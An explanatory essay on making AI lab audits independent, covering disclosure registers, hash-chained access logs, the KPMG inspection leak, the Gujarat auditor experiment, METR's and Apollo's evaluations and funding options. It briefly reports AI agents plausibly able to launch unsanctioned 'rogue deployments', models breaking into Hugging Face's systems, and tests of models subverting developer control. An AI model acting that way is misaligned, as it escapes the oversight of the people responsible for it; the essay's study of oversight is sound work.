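A register that depends on members' honesty and memory will have gaps. The FDA's consultants found such gaps in the disclosure statements that advisers with known conflicts had published in journals. Journals have different rules, so a formal register might be more complete.

Publishing the register lets outsiders look for omissions, as Bak-Coleman did when he noticed a METR researcher's earlier job at OpenAI. But he did so on his own initiative, and a public authority shouldn't depend on outsiders to do that. It has only seven members, so it can check every declaration.

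The simplest way to check panel members' disclosures is to ask the labs. Federal law requires drug companies to report what they pay doctors, so nobody has to rely on the doctors' own accounts. Each AI lab could similarly report which panel members it has employed, paid or discussed a job with, and which of them own its shares. The authority would then compare the labs' reports with the members' disclosures and ask about any differences.

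Comparing a panel member's disclosures with the lab's own list of ties would work well for past jobs and fees. It would become less useful for shares once a lab went public, because most investors would then hold them through brokers. It would also miss ties the lab doesn't know about, such as when a donor to a member's institute owns part of the lab. And if the lab and the member both wanted to hide a job offer, neither list would include it.

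### What an access log should record

A list of opened files would miss much of what matters in an audit, including what the lab refused to provide and who changed the draft. A useful log for the seven-member panel would have at least these fields:

| Field | Example | Problem it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Member 4 | A recused member opens the lab's files |
| Item | March monitoring records, second version | A finding relies on a file nobody opened |
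| Time | 6 May, 14:10 to 14:25 | Someone spends 15 minutes on a thousand pages |
| Purpose | Looking for gaps in monitoring | Someone reads files unrelated to the audit |
| Refused requests | Lab A declines to provide the April records, citing customer privacy | Refusals cluster around one system |
| Contacts with lab staff | 40-minute call with a manager about the draft | The lab lobbies a reviewer before a grade changes |
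| Changes to drafts | Member 2 changes "critical" to "significant" and gives a reason | One person repeatedly softens findings |

The entry for a refused request should include the dates of the request and the answer, because a lab can refuse without saying so by delaying until the audit is over.

The record of draft changes may be the most valuable field, because the published report contains only the final grade. The authority can't tell from the log whether a change was right. But if one member has softened six grades for one lab and none for the other three, the authority knows which decisions someone else should repeat.

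Logging changes to grades and conclusions once the first full draft exists would be enough. If the panel logged every keystroke, reviewers might avoid writing a harsh first draft or might settle the wording by phone.

### How a hash chain exposes a deletion

A log is weak evidence if someone can quietly delete an embarrassing entry. In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving a trace. One way to build it is with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The fingerprint of each new entry depends on both its own text and the fingerprint before it:

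*h*<sub>n</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>n−1</sub>, *e*<sub>n</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>n</sub> is the new entry, *h*<sub>n−1</sub> is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function.

In a toy version, a number represents each entry's text. An entry's fingerprint is the remainder when 31 times the previous fingerprint, plus the entry's number, is divided by 997. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is zero.

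| Entry | Its number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Member 4 opens the March records | 412 | 0 × 31 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. Lab A refuses to provide the April records | 187 | 412 × 31 + 187 = 12,959 | 995 |
| 3. A manager at Lab A phones Member 2 | 650 | 995 × 31 + 650 = 31,495 | 588 |
| 4. Member 2 changes "critical" to "significant" | 239 | 588 × 31 + 239 = 18,467 | 521 |

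Suppose someone deletes the phone call from the log. Anyone who checks the log will then calculate entry 4's fingerprint from that of entry 2, which gives 995 × 31 + 239 = 31,084 and a remainder of 177. The log shows 521, so something is missing.

A careful forger would replace 521 with 177 and recalculate every later fingerprint to make the shortened log look consistent. To guard against this, the panel should regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone outside, such as a court or another public body. If that body recorded 521 on Friday, a log that shows 177 for the same entry on Monday can't be the original.

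A forger could easily cheat the toy version by rewording entry 4 until its number came to 583, which would restore the 521. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 have so many possible fingerprints that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

If the panel deposits a hash chain's fingerprint every Friday, someone could delete Thursday's last entries before the deposit without leaving a trace, so a daily deposit is better. The chain can show that an entry is missing, but restoring it takes a backup copy. The chain also can't detect entries that were false from the start or events that nobody recorded.

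### Who should hold and read the log?

Neither the organisation under audit nor the reviewers should hold the only copy of the access log, since either might want to remove something. The public authority that appoints the panel is a better choice, and a separate body should receive the log's daily fingerprint.

Evaluators already keep their own logs. METR streams logs from most of its platforms to a central system that checks for signs of unauthorised access to data, and it escalates alerts that nobody resolves within 12 hours. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its output, and METR reviews access rights periodically. It also records slips and near misses. These measures mainly protect labs' secrets. An access log meant to protect the public would also have to record what the lab refused to show and how the findings changed.

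A lab will keep some logs whatever the panel does, because it needs to know who is using its systems. The European Commission can have this logging switched off. A panel without that power could still hide what it is looking for by requesting a whole year of monitoring records, copying them to the authority's computers and reading the one suspicious week there.

Someone also has to read the panel's log. An ethics officer at the authority could run an automated check of the log against the recusal list every night and review the draft changes before each report comes out. Members should be able to see their own entries and correct mistakes by adding a new entry. The lab could ask the officer to investigate a suspected leak but shouldn't be able to browse the log.

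The authority could publish a summary of the log with each audit report, giving the number of requests, each refusal with the lab's reason, and any contacts between the lab's managers and the panel about the draft. Also publishing the log's latest fingerprint would commit the authority to the full log without revealing its contents. The authority could release the full log, without the names of lab staff, a few years later, when fewer technical details would be sensitive.

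### How inspection plans reached KPMG

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects a selection of each large accounting firm's audits. Its inspectors had found a high rate of faults in the audits of one of those firms, KPMG, which had made improvement a priority.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB, the audit regulator. According to the SEC, Sweet told his supervisors that he had taken confidential material with him, and two of them encouraged him to share it. He also asked Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the PCAOB, to send him more. She did so while seeking a job at KPMG, and joined the firm that summer. In 2016 and 2017 another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, told Holder which audits the regulator planned to inspect. SEC Actions' *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC* describes the 2016 leak as a list of 13 clients,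 which Wada passed on after missing a promotion.

The leaked material also included the regulator's criteria for choosing audits and the areas its inspectors would focus on. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how senior KPMG staff then oversaw revisions to working papers for audits that the firm had already signed off. The SEC found that this substantially improved KPMG's inspection results for 2016. Those results therefore measured how well KPMG could revise files it knew would be inspected.

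An internal source at KPMG seems to have exposed the leak. KPMG said in April 2017 that the source had alerted it that February and that it had then informed the regulators. The SEC's announcement of the penalty doesn't mention access logs, so it is unclear whether the regulator had records that could have revealed the leak sooner.

An access log would probably have been more useful against Holder than against Wada. According to SEC Actions' *KPMG Partner, PCAOB Official Guilty Stealing Board Inspection Schedules*, Holder had recused herself from matters involving KPMG so that she could seek a job there. If she opened KPMG material after that, a nightly comparison of the log with the recusal list would have revealed it. Removing her access to KPMG's files on the day she recused herself would have been better still. Wada was an inspections leader and may have had a good reason to open the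 inspection list, in which case his log entry would have looked like everyone else's.

A small panel has the same difficulty. If all seven members can see the plan for testing Lab A and it leaks, all seven are suspects even with an access log. If only two members need the plan, limiting access to them would reduce the suspects to two. The panel could also pick its samples at random on the morning it asks for them, so there is no list to leak beforehand.

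The same case is a reason not to let an audited organisation control the records. The SEC found that some KPMG staff had lowered the pass mark on internal training exams by changing a number in a web link, and sometimes passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

Courts threw out most of the criminal cases against individuals. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* explains that, after a ruling in another case, the government conceded it hadn't proved that the regulator's confidential information was "property", which its fraud charges required. In December 2023 an appeals court sent the cases against Wada and a former KPMG partner back for dismissal. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that the convictions of Holder, Sweet and two others were also thrown out. Individuals could still face civil and professional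 penalties. The PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former vice chair of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved, at the time its largest penalty on an individual in a settled case.

An authority that appoints an AI audit panel shouldn't rely on general fraud law to deter leaks of the panel's test plans. It would be safer to ban such leaks expressly, in the law that creates the panel or in the members' contracts.

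### The dismissals at OpenAI

Recording contacts can expose reviewers who are too close to a lab, but it also identifies the lab employees who talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI shows why those employees might worry.

At the start of October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.

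OpenAI disputes this version. It said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It has not said publicly what each of them did.

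In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies the company was still developing during the investigation. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking information about a new model's design to the press.

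OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she later asked the IT department to remove that access, that the department failed to do so, and that she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers may be wrong about what the policies allowed, and OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing details about former employees. Neither side has said that a log of contacts with METR led to the dismissals. But the dispute shows how much can depend on how people interpret a record. A log would show that Wang opened the message, but without the earlier request to IT and her report to the executive, readers couldn't tell whether she was snooping or had clicked on the wrong line.

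The letter warned that the dismissals could make OpenAI's remaining staff afraid to work with outside safety groups, and that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. However, OpenAI chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors in November. It is harder to find out whether employees have become more guarded, since those who are afraid are unlikely to say so.

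A panel can reduce the risk to employees by keeping its record of contacts from the lab and using code names for lab staff, as METR uses code names for unreleased models. It can also interview more people than it needs to. If a lab knows that the panel spoke to 15 employees, any of whom could have revealed a problem, it has a one in 15 chance of guessing the source. If only two of them knew about the problem, the chance is one in two, however many others the panel interviewed.

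Even with these steps, a lab can check its own calendars, messages and door records. Employees also need a way to reach the panel outside the lab's systems, and they need written rules, agreed before the audit, on what they may share. With such rules, Korbak would have known the limits, and OpenAI could have pointed to the one it thought he had crossed.

### Job talks and other gaps in the log

METR's evaluator could discuss a job with Anthropic without opening any files, so an access log would have shown nothing unusual. Access logs also don't record a conversation over dinner, an unwritten promise, or a photo of a screen taken on a private phone. The authority can ask members and labs to declare job talks, and can punish anyone who lies about them, but it will rarely discover undeclared job talks unless someone reports them.

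A panel member's reasons are just as hard to record. Suppose a member never asks for the April monitoring records. They might have run out of time, thought the records unimportant, or wanted to spare a friend who runs the system. The log would look the same in all three cases, and even the member might not know the real reason.

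## Can a lab influence an audit through selection, payment and access?

The seven-member panel could depend on Lab A if Lab A chose it, paid it and decided what it could see. This would be true even if no member had ever worked for a lab, owned shares in one or wanted a job at one, and the panel's access log was in order.

This dependence can arise even when every payment is proper. Illinois bars audit fees that depend on the result, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks evaluators to refuse any such reward. But a flat fee still leaves next year's contract at stake. Suppose that contract is worth $1 million and a harsh finding would cut the chance of renewal from 80% to 40%. The harsh finding would then cost the panel $400,000 on average.

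Splitting the bill among the labs doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If four labs paid equal shares, each would supply 25% of the panel's income, well above the 10% or 15% at which one client usually counts as a threat to a financial auditor's independence. A lab that pays nothing can also have power over an evaluator, because it can withdraw the access the evaluator needs to produce any findings.

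### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditors for half of the plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential had needed an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. The regulator certified audit teams and could strike off those that filed false reports. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Despite these rules, everyone involved told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

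Prices suggested that some auditors weren't taking measurements. Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

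- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
- **Central pay.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited such plants themselves.
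- **Incentive pay.** In the second year, auditors' fees also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average fee stayed the same.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

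Most of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors reported 73% of particulate readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. A narrow pass probably attracts less attention than a spotless result. A reviewer of an AI lab could do something similar by listing many small faults and never calling one critical, so a report with many criticisms isn't necessarily independent.

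Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still misreported some results, putting 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This makes it unlikely that the reform worked by attracting more honest auditors, and suggests that the terms of the work mattered more.

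About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had other evidence that the extreme readings were real, so the larger estimate is defensible, but the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

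Honest reports probably led to less pollution because the regulator had serious penalties and used them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator cut off electricity or water to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits, and it was harshest on plants far above the pollution limit. An accurate audit of an AI lab may have much less effect if nobody can act on the result.

### Which part of the reform worked?

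The experiment can't show how much each part of the new rules contributed, because every plant under them got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together from the start. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately.

They also expected the parts to depend on each other. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, a plant could still look for a lenient one, even if a central pool paid the bill. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still accept a private payment from the plant.

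Incentive pay began later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, interrupting a steady decline. Given the timing, the new pay formula may have caused the jump. But all the plants in the reformed group got the formula at once, so something else that happened to them at the same time could also explain it.

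The evidence that back-checks improved accuracy on their own is more tentative. After a back-check at one plant under the old rules, the audit firm tended to report more accurately at other plants under those rules, apparently because it realised that someone might check those readings too.

Random assignment and central pay should work fairly well for an AI panel too, because they remove a lab's power to reward a mild report with another contract. Back-checks are harder to copy. A college can measure the smoke from the same chimney two weeks later, but whether an AI problem is "significant" or "critical" is a matter of judgment. A second AI team could still repeat tests and searches of records, and grade the same evidence without seeing the first team's grades.

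Incentive pay is riskier for an AI panel. If reviewers earned more for agreeing with a second team, they might write whatever they expected that team to write. Limiting such pay to checkable facts, such as the number of missing monitoring records, would be safer.

### Credit ratings paid for by borrowers

Companies that borrow money usually pay for their own credit ratings, and they can often go to another agency if they dislike one agency's opinion. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, while investors paid the other. The gap between the ratings was larger where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

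The comparison is convincing because both agencies rated the same company, so a gap between their ratings can't simply mean that one had stronger clients. Besides the payment model, better information could explain the gap, since an agency that works for a company may learn more about it. But better information alone wouldn't obviously make the gap grow with the amount of business at stake.

Duflo and colleagues also describe a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of bundles of debt known as CDOs. At one rating agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The more the two teams disagreed about a CDO, the more likely it was to be downgraded later. This suggests that people who negotiate with the labs for a panel should not also grade them.

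### METR's Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) shows how an evaluator can depend on labs even when it takes no money from them. METR investigated whether AI agents inside a lab could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

The labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each lab, each lab decided which of its secrets METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The public report concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them very hard to stop.

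The labs had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

But any lab could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A fifth lab could have started the process, disliked its private report and withdrawn without the public learning it had taken part.

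When labs can withdraw from an audit without disclosure, the published results can be misleading even if every sentence is true and nobody softens a finding. Suppose, hypothetically, that a quarter of labs have a serious problem and 60% of those withdraw when they learn of it. If all the other labs stay, only about 12% of the labs in the published report will have the problem, less than half the true rate.

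METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit. This need also affected smaller decisions, such as setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and trying not to invite obvious comparisons between the labs. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

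The last of these is partly good practice, since careful reviewers should leave out claims they can't defend. The worry is that unflattering claims about a lab might have to meet a higher standard than reassuring ones. METR said it stood by its conclusions despite these pressures, and that redacted information was not important to those conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, as they did in November, when Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind METR's findings.

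METR could reasonably argue that the concessions were worth making. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the deeper access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Perhaps no lab would have joined without the option of a silent exit. These are good reasons to accept the concessions in a first voluntary pilot, but weaker reasons to repeat them every year, because a lab is most likely to use the exit when its results are worst.

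A small change would make withdrawals public while keeping participation voluntary. The evaluator could publish the list of participants on the first day and later report which labs had left and at what stage. A lab could still leave for a harmless reason and say what it was.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI over access

A lab can also take part for the full term but limit what the evaluator can examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Even an evaluator who does excellent work may miss such a problem if the lab gives access only to the finished model.

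Apollo's pilot at OpenAI was meant to go further. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo would assess four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests did not provoke it.
3. Models had not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and training checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), along with relevant data, monitoring systems and staff.

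In early December 2026, less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued.

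Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too limited to assess the four claims. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

The two sides' statements may be less contradictory than they sound, because Chen was talking about initial access, which could grow, while Meinke was talking about the full scope. The word "selected" also left OpenAI a lot of discretion from the start. Without the full agreement and the messages that followed, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke a promise or Apollo expected more than it had secured.

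If Meinke's description is accurate, though, Apollo can't do the job as announced. One part of one model's training might help test the first claim for that model, but it would reveal almost nothing about what models had done during internal use.

OpenAI also limits which staff Apollo can talk to. NPR reported that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the conversation. Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

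METR's terms at OpenAI suggest a better way to set the scope. Its first assessment there will cover OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results). METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. Both sides can check which run is the largest, whereas a scope of "selected checkpoints" lets the lab choose the checkpoints after signing.

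The dispute also shows that an evaluator can complain while it still needs a lab's cooperation. Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. That right doesn't give Apollo the missing data, but it lets Apollo contradict OpenAI publicly if OpenAI presents a narrow audit as a broad one.

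### Four ways to reduce a lab's control

The main proposals give the power to select, pay and dismiss auditors to different people. The table shows a typical version of each.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audit | The lab | The lab, donors or the evaluator | The lab or the evaluator |
| Pooled assessment fund | The fund | Mostly the labs, through the fund | The fund; a lab can still refuse access unless a law or contract prevents it |
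| Random assignment from a licensed list | A lottery | A common pool | The licensing body |
| Public auditors | A public authority | Taxpayers or an industry levy | The authority, or a legislature that cuts its budget |
| Mandatory insurance | Probably the insurer, but the lab may choose the insurer | The lab, through its premium | The insurer, or a lab that changes insurer |

Changing who pays an auditor doesn't by itself give the auditor access. A pooled fund could choose Apollo and pay it generously, and OpenAI could still let it examine only one part of one model's training. Each arrangement therefore also needs to give the auditor a right to evidence, backed by law or by a contract that the lab can't easily abandon.

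### A pooled assessment fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that labs pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each lab contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they used, that came to about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large US companies pay for financial audits.

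An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. It would rotate assessors who worked with a single company and give assessors a protected way to report interference. The plan's model is Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first of these, an association to inspect and insure steam boilers.

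The main objection is that the labs would still jointly control the money. They compete for customers, but they all benefit from cheap and undemanding audits. One lab could also dominate. If four labs contributed $50 million, $30 million, $15 million and $10 million, the largest would supply 48% of the fund and could do a lot of damage by threatening to leave. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should start the fund, so the labs might shape its rules before anyone else had a say.

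If a law made the contribution compulsory and set the rate, and a public body collected the money, no lab could punish the fund by leaving. Labs could still lobby for a lower rate, but they would have to do so in public, and the cut would affect every assessor, so they couldn't use the money to punish one assessor over a report.

### Random assignment from a licensed list

A public body could license several audit organisations and draw lots to decide which one audits each lab. In the earlier example, a panel would lose $400,000 on average by writing a harsh report. If that panel were one of five equally sized organisations on the list, it would have a 20% chance of auditing Lab A next year whatever it wrote this year. Leniency would no longer help it get the next contract, but a job offer to one of its auditors could still have the same effect as before.

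Several American plans would license auditors but not assign them by lottery. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest AI labs to hire licensed "independent verification organisations". Connecticut has created a pilot under which the state can approve up to five such organisations. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that labs would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them under such plans.

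Evidence from Gujarat strongly supports that objection. The regulator there also licensed the auditors, but those whom the plants chose and paid still filed false reports on a large scale.

Supporters of the licensing model argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency does, and that competition will improve their methods. The nonprofit Fathom developed model legislation for this approach. In the version that its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes, the government sets standards and AI companies choose whether to seek verification. But verifiers would compete for the labs' business, and a lab may prefer an easy verifier to a skilled one. If verification is optional, a lab that expects to fail can also stay out, which has much the same effect as a silent exit.

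A lottery would draw from a very short list of evaluators, and some of them would have to drop out because of conflicts of interest. A random draw could also send the wrong specialists to a lab. Apollo specialises in whether models deceive their developers, while other evaluators have more experience with biological risks or monitoring.

The authority could deal with this by dividing each audit by subject and drawing an auditor for each subject by lottery from a separate list. The lottery would stop the lab from choosing its auditor even if a list had only two qualified organisations. If a list had only one, the authority would have to rely on central pay and back-checks until more organisations qualified.

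### Public auditors

A government could employ the auditors itself or appoint a panel of independent experts. The main advantage is that the law could let a public auditor demand evidence and fine a lab that refuses, so the lab couldn't end the audit by withdrawing its invitation.

Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. That weakness is real, but it isn't permanent. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people with this expertise if it pays for them.

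A more lasting objection is that a lab could capture the public appointer. Stigler would have expected it to try, since one friendly minister might help a lab more than seven friendly reviewers. Even without pressure from a lab, a government may want a mild or harsh panel for its own reasons, which can affect first appointments as much as reappointments. Public inspection also has a mixed record in Gujarat, where the High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because the regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing.

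A government can make capture harder by dividing the power to appoint panel members. Suppose a legislature chose three of the seven members, a scientific academy two and a court two. A lab would then have to influence at least two of these bodies to get a majority. A separate body could set the budget several years ahead, so that a minister couldn't cut it after an unwelcome report. Dividing appointments wouldn't help if all three bodies shared an outlook. But appointments and budgets are usually public, so journalists and opposition politicians are more likely to notice a captured appointer than pressure in a private contract.

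### Mandatory insurance

LawAI prefers requiring labs to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a lab's risks has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a financial reason to assess them accurately. An ordinary auditor usually earns the same fee whether or not the lab later causes a disaster.

An insurer may want more safety than its customers do. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it. The owner ignores the benefit to the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street gains from it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several labs and many of the businesses that use their models might pay for safety research that no single lab would fund.

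Insurers could also ask for audits that the law doesn't require. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Fortune that companies buying AI models, and their insurers, might demand audits (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

The main objection is that insurers may not be able to assess the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't tell which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly learned to price risks without making their customers safer.

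This objection is stronger for the thousands of businesses that use AI than for a handful of labs. If a lab couldn't legally operate without insurance, an insurer could demand deep access before covering it. But the insurer would still need the same scarce experts as everyone else, and those experts would then depend on the insurer.

Insurers have a further incentive to be careless about rare disasters. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim. A fair premium would be at least $10 million a year. An insurer that charged $8 million would win the business from a more careful competitor and have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. By then it would have collected $80 million, and the managers who set the price might have left. Labs could shop for an optimistic insurer much as they can shop for a lenient auditor.

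Requiring insurers to hold enough capital to pay large claims would reduce this temptation. Assigning risk assessors at random and giving every insurer the same assessment would also reduce it.

No insurer will cover an unlimited loss. If a policy stops at $5 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe costs the insurer no more than a $5 billion accident, so it has little reason to spend more to prevent the larger one. Some insurers want less exposure even to ordinary mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for errors by AI agents and chatbots. If no company offered the required cover, a government would have to provide it, lower the requirement or stop the labs from operating.

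An insurer also has no obvious reason to publish what its assessors find. It can respond to a serious weakness by raising the premium, and the public might never learn why. A law that relied on insurers to check labs would therefore need to make them publish their findings, with the same limits on redaction as any other audit.
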